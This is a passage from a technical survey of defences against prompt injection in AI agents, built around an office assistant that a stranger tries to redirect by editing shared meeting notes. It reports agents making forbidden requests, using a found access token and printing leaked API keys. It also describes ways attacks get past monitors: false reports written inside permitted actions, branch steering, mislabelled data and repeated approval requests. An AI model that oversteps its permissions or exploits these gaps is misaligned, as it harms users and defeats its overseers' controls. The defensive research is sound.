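send_email(to = contacts["Bob"], attach = search result)   once
anything else                                              deny
```

The comparison is with an allowlist of the same three tools and two checks on the recipient. The naive check accepts any address that contains the company's domain name, while the hardened one accepts only addresses at exactly that domain.

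| Proposed call | Tool allowlist | Naive check | Hardened check | Task-bound policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send the document to an ordinary outside address | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send it to an outside address that contains the company's domain name | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send it to another employee | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
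| Send it to Bob | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send it to Bob with a false message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the task-bound policy stops someone inside the company from redirecting the document to themselves. But it would also block the email if Bob had really changed his address and put the new one in the notes, so the user would have to update the contacts first.

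The policy can't ensure that Bob gets the right document either. The document's title has to come from the notes, so a stranger who changes the title there could make the assistant send Bob a different file from the same folder.

### Four monitors on the same attacks

In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues compared four such checks, which they call monitors, on 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools. The tasks ranged from office work to changing industrial settings. They first ran each monitor on 33 attack variants that would cause an unauthorised effect if nothing stopped them. They then tested each monitor using the two small Qwen models from their spotlighting tests as agents.

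| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allowlist | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strongest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor let only 2 and 12 attacks through. All 14 came from the same task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and wrote a false one. This monitor also had a rule against sending out confidential data, so the capabilities alone don't explain why so few attacks succeeded.

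The naive and hardened checks did about equally well in tests with real models because the attacks in those tests didn't vary the form of their arguments. The naive checks admitted three times as many of the 33 variants, which did vary the form, as the hardened checks did. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks would have no reason to harden the checks.

The strongest monitor also helped when there was no attack. Qwen2.5-1.5B often took unauthorised actions by mistake, and blocking them raised the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 50% to 71%. Qwen2.5-7B completed 99% with or without the monitor.

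However, the strongest monitor's permissions were identical to the answer key the researchers used to identify unauthorised actions. The low attack success rates against it therefore show what a nearly perfect policy can do, not how easily a developer could write one. Spotlighting with a detector did even better against the fixed attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, but new wording might get past it. The monitor limits what an attack can achieve, however it is worded.

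### Simulated attackers and a limit on approvals

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran simulations based on assumptions about how models, attackers and human reviewers behave. In the worst case, where the attacker controls the model and tries every variant, severe actions got past the tool allowlist in 62% of episodes and past the task-bound monitor in none.

In the simulation, an incomplete policy also led to more harm. With the task-bound monitor in place and every rule present, the average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10. It rose to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and to 3.21 when the chance was 60%.

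Another simulation had a human reviewer but no monitor. The attacker got at least one severe action approved in every episode just by asking repeatedly. Even when the researchers assumed that the reviewer never tired, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of episodes.

A fixed limit on approval requests helped. After the limit, code denied every further request in that episode.

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
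|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

The limit works by restricting the number of attempts. The exact figures mean little because the simulated reviewer started out catching 90% of violations. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer, so a single request might be enough to get past a real reviewer. A limit is still easy to add, but it can't replace the monitor.

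### Who writes the policy

Three recent systems, Progent, AgentCap and Agenra, enforce policies in code but differ in where the policies come from.

| | Progent | AgentCap | Agenra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A language model, for each task | The organisation that deploys the agent | The application's developers |
| What it can restrict | Tools and argument values, with updates as tool results arrive | Actions, stated purposes, required earlier steps, combinations of permissions, sources of sensitive arguments, number of calls and time | Actions, resources, number of calls, sensitivity of data, trusted lookups and which operation produced an argument |
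| Main evidence | Benchmark tests | Benchmark tests and automated analysis of the policy | Machine-checked proofs and tests of policy changes |

In AgentCap's example policy for a bank, an agent can send money only after checking the balance. Permission covers one transfer and expires after 30 seconds. The recipient must also appear in trusted material, such as the user's request. If the recipient appears only in text that an outsider could have written, AgentCap blocks the transfer.

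Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tools. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and with GPT-5.4 it fell from 33.2% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero for GPT-5.4.

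The policies had gaps despite the zeros. Some attacks on GPT-4o, which ran under the same policies, succeeded because a policy didn't protect an argument or didn't mark a field as untrusted. GPT-5.4 presumably never made the calls that would have exploited those gaps. Other successful attacks on GPT-4o needed only a text reply, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

In the same tests with GPT-4o, AgentCap's agent completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks and Progent's completed 68.0%. Progent's model-written policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls. The comparison probably favours AgentCap, because its developers ran the tests and wrote their policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, though before testing. They ran each setting once.

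AgentCap can also check a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, it found that an agent could never delete a customer's record, because a required earlier permission conflicted with a ban on combining permissions.

Agenra focuses on what happens when developers change a policy. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, and the next lets it delete file A once. A developer then widens the first permission to allow one deletion of either file. Agenra counts each call against the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can call delete on A twice.

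Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a policy change keeps every previously allowed sequence of calls working. They checked the proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. On 51 policy changes that they wrote themselves, the system certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke it. They also proved that if a policy requires an argument to come from a particular operation, the code admits the call only when the argument came from that operation.

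These proofs don't show that a policy is safe. In the main example, an agent may send Alice the public fields of a report once. A change that allows a second email preserves all existing work but breaks the user's restriction. The original policy also let an agent run unrelated text through the approved cleaning step and send that to Alice instead. Adding one more rule closed this gap. The proofs also assume that calls run one at a time, that the Python code around the verified core is correct, and that the directory returns Alice's real address.

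When a model writes the policy, enforcement is only as good as that model's judgement. Suppose it writes the office assistant's policy from the user's request alone. The stranger can't influence the policy, but if the model doesn't know Bob's address, it must either allow any recipient or block an email the user wants. If it updates the policy after reading the notes, it can permit the address it finds there, but that address may be the stranger's, and the code would then allow the email to go to the stranger.

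Having people write the policies avoids this problem but requires more work. Developers can write rules for a bank transfer in advance, but not for every request a general assistant might receive.

### How much unneeded privilege remains

A test of attack success can make a loose policy look safe if the agent never tries the calls the policy should block. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) therefore presented calls directly to five defences without running the agent.

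One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent, which requires a call that changes one scheduled payment to 1,200. Ajar presents that call to the defence, then others that the task doesn't need, such as changing the amount to 0.01 or redirecting another payment to an attacker. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its policies, Progent allowed the correct amount and all three incorrect ones. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from, blocked all four.

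Ajar produced 10,471 such tests from 97 tasks. Its score for unneeded privilege is:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of all unneeded calls)

The weights are 1 for a reversible read or draft of the user's own data, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money. A separate score is the average share of required calls that the defence allowed.

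Two reference policies help to interpret the results. One allows the right tools for each task with any arguments, and the other allows only the right arguments, which the researchers took from the benchmark's answers. All five defences used Sonnet 5 to make their decisions:

| Defence or reference policy | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Change in tasks completed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
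| Permission Assistant (a model judges each call) | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 |
| AC4A (a model writes one policy per task) | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not scored | −3.4 |
| Right tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | Not tested |
| Right tools and arguments | 0.2% | 91% | Not tested |

The first four defences left much less privilege open than a tool allowlist, but at least 40 times as much as the policy with exact arguments. Both reference policies are simple allowlists, so most of the difference between them comes from knowing what the task requires, which better enforcement code wouldn't provide.

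The ranking of the first four is not reliable because their confidence intervals overlap. Leakage is also a poor indicator of usefulness. Progent and AC4A had nearly the same leakage, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A.

Progent's policy updates appear useful, since its leakage rose to 16.1% when Sharma and colleagues prevented it from changing its initial policy. They tested this on benign tasks, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker's text could make an update loosen the policy.

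Auto mode left far more privilege open than the others, but it is designed to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. It also refused the fewest legitimate calls. The researchers tested it by telling the agent in its system prompt to make each call, which may have affected auto mode's decisions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

In all five defences, a model either judged the calls or wrote the policy or program that determined the answer. Repeating the same test changed between 2% and 9% of the answers. The same request can therefore produce a different policy on another run, although this doesn't undermine enforcement once a policy exists. The scores also depend on how Ajar defines what a task needs, because the benchmark itself confirmed only 27% of the labels.

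### Rules in a file and rules at a gate

Only the model applies instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, even though they may look like policies. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file with a *gate*, ordinary code that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service.

Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode, which used a DeepSeek model) worked on tasks that might tempt them to cross a boundary, for example by using a forbidden route when the approved one failed. Dhuri turned off the vendors' permission prompts. In 90 steps behind the gate, the agents made five attempts to cross a boundary, three without the rules file and two with it. All five came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every one, including an attempt in which the agent sent seven forbidden requests.

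These counts are too small to show whether the file changed anything. Dhuri registered four predictions about boundaries, and all four ended in "no verdict" because each condition had 15 runs and the plan required at least 20. Because of a script error, the runs with and without the rules file all used the gate, except in tests of a planted software package, which had no gate. The results for the predictions about bugs, fading attention to the rules, and test scores were inconclusive.

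With a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those seven. The agents seldom sent such requests, but did so often enough to justify the gate.

The rules file may still have been useful. In all five relevant runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the agent tried to use one and the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to rely on, but they fit the idea that written rules can reduce how often an agent attempts something they forbid.

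The file also unexpectedly affected ordinary work. One rule required certain requests to carry a key that prevents the same request from taking effect twice, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex applied the first rule even where the task hadn't asked for the key, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in this part of the study changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex's interpretation was defensible. A rule in prose makes a poor security control because different models can interpret the same sentence differently.

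The gate had an easier job than most policies. Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and could list them all.

### Scoped credentials and sandboxes

An agent can bypass a policy check if it can reach the mail server by another route with working credentials. *Scoped credentials* reduce this risk because the service accepts them only for certain actions. An agent with a read-only mail credential can't email Bob's document to anyone, even if the harness has a bug.

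AgentCap applies the same idea to each tool call. After the policy allows a call, the agent receives a signed token for a particular action and resource, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A separate gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. But if the mail tool behind the gateway still holds a password for the whole account, bypassing the gateway would give full access to the account.

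An agent can pass part of its authority to a subagent in the same session, but it can't increase it. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further times the authority can be passed on. The subagent's token, marked with a prime, must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Such checks limit the harm a misled subagent can do, but it can still misuse any authority it received.

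A secret that isn't in the agent's environment can't leak from there. Dhuri accidentally left API keys for four companies in every agent's environment, and during one run OpenCode listed the environment and printed all four. No run used another company's key, but the agents had never needed most of the keys.

Sandboxes limit a program's authority through the operating system. They are particularly useful for shell commands, most of which Weng's prototype couldn't inspect, because they can restrict a command without interpreting it. If a sandbox blocks network access, a script running inside it can't upload a file, however the upload is disguised.

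But a sandbox doesn't prevent harm within its limits, and it does little for the office assistant, because the assistant needs access to the email service. A credential that only allows email to known recipients would help more.

### Harm inside a permitted action

Even if a policy allows only the right action on the right resource, the content can still be harmful. The assistant might send Bob the correct document with a false message or a link to a fraudulent website. Checking the recipient more strictly wouldn't help, because the recipient is correct.

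In all 14 attacks that got past the strongest monitor with real models, the agent's task was to write a status report on the pressure in an industrial system, and the attacker wanted the report to give a false reading. The agent had permission to write that file, so the monitor allowed the write. Aljumaily and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the report contained the attacker's exact phrase, so they may have missed false reports that were worded differently.

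They also gave every file write a severity of 3 out of 10, whatever the file contained. A false pressure reading could be much more severe if an engineer acted on it. The low average harm in their simulations therefore depends partly on this choice.

A policy can catch some false content if the correct value is available to code. For example, the application could insert the pressure directly from the sensor and let the model write only the surrounding text. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether the content is true. In simulation, attacks by a fully compromised model succeeded in 23.1% of episodes. This fell to 8.7% when permitted actions were sent to a human whenever the agent had read untrusted content. The reduction assumes the reviewer can recognise a false report, which in the pressure example means knowing the real pressure.

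## Keeping untrusted data away from the plan

The monitor let the false pressure reading through because it checked which file the agent wrote but not where the contents came from. The office assistant has the same problem if Bob works outside the company and isn't in the user's contacts. A policy that lets the user write to new people would accept both Bob's address and the stranger's. The two calls use the same tool and attachment, and each has one unfamiliar recipient. They differ only in whether the user or the stranger chose that recipient.

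The origin of an email's contents also matters. A paragraph sent to a supplier is harmless if the agent took it from a public brochure, but a leak if it came from the payroll file. AgentCap and Agenra check the origin of certain arguments. Other designs give every value a *provenance label* that records where it came from and who may see it. They also keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

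### Two models with different powers

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant between two models. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them in named variables. The office assistant's task would go like this:

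1. The privileged model asks for the meeting notes. The controller fetches them and stores them as $NOTES. The privileged model receives only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for the document's title and Bob's address. The controller gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores its answers as $TITLE and $ADDRESS.
3. The privileged model asks for a file search using $TITLE, and the controller stores the result as $FILE.
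4. The privileged model asks to send $FILE to $ADDRESS. The controller fills in the real values and sends the email.

If the stranger's text says to delete the user's mailbox, the quarantined model may well try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The design assumes that this model can "go rogue at any moment". The privileged model may read the quarantined model's answer only if code can verify that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as a list of categories.

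Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the design. Users can also send it such text themselves by pasting a stranger's words into their own request.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from a group at Google DeepMind, identified another weakness. In its example, a user asks the system to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. The attacker doesn't need to add an action, because the plan already includes an email and the quarantined model supplies the recipient. If the meeting notes mislead that model into returning a stranger's address, $ADDRESS contains that address and the controller sends the file there. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt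 injection attacks*, acknowledged the flaw, which was new to him.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. *Control-flow integrity* means untrusted data can't change which calls the plan contains, their order or the conditions for running them. *Data-flow security* means untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. The dual-model pattern provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

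### How CaMeL handles Bob's document

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, keeps the two models and adds provenance labels. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request alone, in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, it might be:

```
notes   = get_notes("last meeting")
title   = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
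file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to = address, attach = file)
```

The program is finished before any model reads the notes, so the stranger's text can't add a line to it. A custom interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. The interpreter can require the quarantined model's answer to have a certain format, such as a valid email address, but the stranger's address would also pass that check.

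The interpreter keeps a record of which values came from which others. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two tags it attaches to each value: *sources*, for where the value came from, and *readers*, for who may read it. Just before the email, the record would look roughly like this:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Shared notes page | People with access to the page |
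| title | Shared notes page, quarantined model | People with access to the page |
| address | Shared notes page, quarantined model | People with access to the page |
| file | User's drive, and the notes that determined which file to fetch | People who may open both the file and the notes |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function, written in ordinary Python, which can check the tags as well as the arguments. In Willison's simplified account of a similar task, the agent may always read email but may send it only to a trusted recipient. A policy for the office assistant could be:

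```
send_email:
    allow if the user typed the address or has it in their contacts
    otherwise ask the user
```

Suppose the stranger has changed the address in the notes. The quarantined model extracts the stranger's address, and the program reaches its last line with that value. The user never typed this address and it isn't in the contacts, so the interpreter stops the program before it sends the email.

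Bob's real address would cause the same interruption if he weren't in the contacts, because the tags show only that someone other than the user could have chosen the address, not whether it is correct. But the interpreter can include in the approval prompt that the address came from a shared page.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces this behaviour in a small formal language for agents. When its CaMeL-style planner took a recipient from an email, the address kept its untrusted label and the attack failed. The paper also proves that, in this language, changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted.

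### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest drop in performance in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

Other researchers measured a larger loss of completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL's released code, connected to AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. The adapter may have lowered CaMeL's completion rate, and the developers of a competing defence ran the test. In Ajar's tests, CaMeL also reduced task completion by about three times the seven percentage points that Debenedetti and colleagues reported. The 77% completion rate therefore seems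 to depend a lot on the setup, while an outside test reproduced the protection against AgentDojo's attacks.

CaMeL also requires people to write and maintain policies, and to answer questions when a policy doesn't settle the matter. Willison is enthusiastic about the design but nervous about this part. He has worked in application security for two decades and still has trouble thinking through such policies.

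This separation could also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be a small one that runs on the user's computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive the user's request but not the emails or notes.

CaMeL's policies also examine only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team with two rules: nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval, and every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the work ends. CaMeL could enforce the approval rule when the program tries to disconnect the computer, but by then the agent may have spent a long time on a plan that was bound to fail. The ticket rule requires something to happen eventually, which a check on a single call can't naturally express.

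CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches all the paths through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the privileged model receives a description of it and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. This check is possible because CaMeL has the whole plan in advance, while an ordinary agent decides each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

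### How labels combine

FIDES, a Microsoft system, keeps that step-by-step way of working and still uses labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two of them. The *integrity label* is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The *confidentiality label* can be the set of people who may read the data. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, its labels are:

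integrity(z) = T if x and y are both T, and U otherwise

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted, and only someone who may read every ingredient may read the result.

FIDES compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic conditions:

- *Trusted action*: the decision to make the call, and every argument that the policy requires to be trusted, must have the label T.
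- *Permitted flow*: if the call sends data d to a set of recipients R, then R ⊆ readers(d).

A policy can require both conditions, but a later version of the work accepts either one for tools that send data out. If the user asks to share something with a new person, the trusted-action condition allows it because the request is trusted.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to combine a budget with the meeting notes:

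| Value | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | T | User, Bob, Carol |
| Meeting notes | U | User, Bob, Dave |
| Summary of both | U | User, Bob |

The permitted-flow condition allows the assistant to send the summary to Bob, even if his address came from the notes, but not to Carol, because she isn't allowed to read them. The trusted-action condition allows the email to Carol if the user named her in the request, the assistant's model hasn't read the notes, and the policy accepts an untrusted message body. Neither condition allows an email to the stranger, because the address came from untrusted text and the stranger isn't allowed to read the notes.

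The same rule would let the assistant send Bob the document without asking the user, as long as Bob already has permission to read both the document and the notes. If he doesn't, which is a likely reason for him to request the document, the user has to approve the email.

### Hiding text from the planner

Once the planning model reads untrusted text, every later decision it makes is labeled untrusted (U), and the trusted-action condition blocks most of what the user wants done. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, as in the dual-model pattern. It hides from the planner only the data that would make the context's label stricter. In an email, for example, the planner might see a trusted date but only a variable name in place of the body.

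The planner sometimes needs information from a variable. It can open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted. It can instead send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model returns yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without opening it.

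An attacker can make a yes-or-no answer wrong, but the answer is too short to contain an instruction. FIDES records each answer's type along with its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no and reject an untrusted paragraph.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, with the number of successful attacks from a separate test:

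| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding text recovered some of the usefulness lost to the policies. On average across the four areas, the share of tasks FIDES completed with policies was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's with the same policies, but about 34 points lower than the ordinary agent's without policies. When FIDES ran without policies, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside.

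Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, such as confusing their names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points. Newer models may do better, but no model can complete the tasks that the policy is supposed to block. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the same behavior an injection attack relies on.

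AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. The zeros come from Costa and colleagues' review of such cases, which excluded those where a policy had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed only some text. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some attacks may still have had an effect.

### Reducing interruptions

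In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (ICLR, 2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that such comparisons make labels look worse than they are. Defences like FIDES and CaMeL cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but the unprotected agents in these tests acted without asking for approval. Real products often ask the user to approve such actions, so the researchers counted approvals as well as completed tasks.

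Prudentia is a new planner built on top of FIDES. The FIDES planner is not given the policies and can lose its chance to act by opening a variable unnecessarily. Prudentia is given the labels and policies, and it has to give a reason before opening a variable.

Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose an email contains ten tasks. If the agent opens it without endorsement, it needs approval for each consequential action and could prompt the user ten times. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten tasks after a single prompt.

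Here are the results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. The approval counts are totals for the tasks the agent completed, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

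(The last approval figure follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.)

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. But with unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use copies of GitLab and Reddit. Across four models, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. However, the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers have written.

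The study's main weakness is its simulated human, who approves every harmless request and stops every attack. Real users do neither reliably. Endorsement also makes each mistake more serious, because if a stranger has added an eleventh task to the email and the user doesn't notice, the agent can carry out that task without another prompt. People might read one email more carefully than ten prompts, but the experiment couldn't show this because it had no human participants.

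### Six patterns and their trade-offs

An application with a narrow job may not need a full labelling system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six simpler ways to build an agent, including the dual-model pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

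| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Any request outside the list, and any follow-up based on a result | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Changing the plan in response to what it finds | The arguments of planned calls, such as an email's text |
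| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines | Free text from the documents, and comparison between them | The answer for the document that contains the injection |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted values only as variables | Planning based on what the variables contain | The values in the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | Steps that the model didn't anticipate | The values that the program processes |
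| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the prompt that would have helped with the reply | The action chosen before the prompt was removed |

The loss is small for some products. A customer-service bot that only needs to find the link to an order or open the password settings can use an action selector. A recruiter who wants to sort CVs can have a separate model assess each one. A dishonest candidate may then improve their own score but can't affect anyone else's.

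Context minimisation is unusual because it protects against the user. In the paper's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query and then loses access to the customer's message, so the message can't influence the quote.

If the user typed Bob's address, planning in advance would be enough for the office assistant, because the stranger could change the email's text but not its recipient. Since the address is in the notes, the assistant also needs the source check that CaMeL adds.

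Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and their patterns deliberately make agents less general. They examine ten applications, including a software engineering agent, which they match only to the dual model pattern.

### Plans that depend on untrusted text

When a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the right sequence of actions depends on the email, so a planner that can't read it can't work out what to do. Costa and colleagues call such tasks *data dependent*. By their count, these make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

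Restricting the quarantined model's answer helps if the planner can list the possible answers in advance, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The planner can't do this for an open-ended request, so either the user endorses the text or the agent works without the guarantee.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for these agents by having the planner write a program with branches for everything that might be on the screen. A quarantined model checks the screen to answer questions such as whether the login page is open, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

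These programs are much larger than CaMeL's usual ones, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved some smaller open models by up to 19%, apparently because careful planning helped them. The loss for leading models is large, but the results show that a planner can operate a computer without ever seeing the screen.

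An attacker still can't add an action to the program, but can mislead the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, and show that it can redirect an agent to a malicious website. Policies are little help, because the same click might save a draft or send a payment, depending on what is under the cursor. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking another model to confirm the answer. Both checks are probabilistic, so they bring back some of the uncertainty the design was meant to remove.

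### Wrong labels and hidden channels

The guarantees also depend on correct labels. If the assistant's developer labels the shared notes as trusted because they are inside the company's workspace, the stranger's address gets the label T and FIDES can allow the email. Anthropic's blanket approval of Hugging Face was a similar mistake.

Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Ordinary developers can't do this because they don't know in advance where the attacks will be. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but warn that this could weaken the guarantee. An attacker would then only have to get past the detector.

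Even correct labels can miss some of the ways information leaks. Suppose the user tells the assistant to email Carol "let's talk" if the notes mention redundancies. The message contains nothing secret, but Carol could learn what the notes say from receiving it. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak, or leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues chose not to, because blocking every such leak would stop the agent from doing almost anything public after reading private data.

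A related problem affects integrity in CaMeL. Consider this program:

```
recipient = "team"
if ask_quarantined("Is this urgent?", notes) == "yes":
    recipient = "board"
```

If the answer is no, the interpreter never runs the last line, and the recipient may keep its trusted label even though the notes determined it. The harm is limited in this example because the attacker can only choose between two recipients that the planner wrote into the program. The flaw matters more where one of the branches is dangerous. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, discusses this criticism from *The LLMbda Calculus* and confirms that the extended system has the same limitation. It also discusses a second criticism, that information can leak when CaMeL retries a failed program.

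### False content that breaks no rule

A stranger who changes the document's title instead of Bob's address can still make the assistant send the wrong file, as under a task-bound policy. The simple CaMeL policy allows the email if Bob is in the user's contacts. If the policy also requires permitted flow, Bob can receive only files he may already open. This prevents a leak, but he can still get the wrong document.

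Summaries have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary of the user's inbox, and the planner would send it without detecting the problem. A policy could require the agent to send only trusted text, but then it couldn't send anyone a summary of outside email. The user has to accept the risk, check the text or do without the feature.

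All these designs also trust the user's request and the planner. If the planner misunderstands the request and writes a program that emails the wrong Bob from the contacts, the email will still go out even if every label is correct. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not as a check on the model's mistakes.

### Use in products

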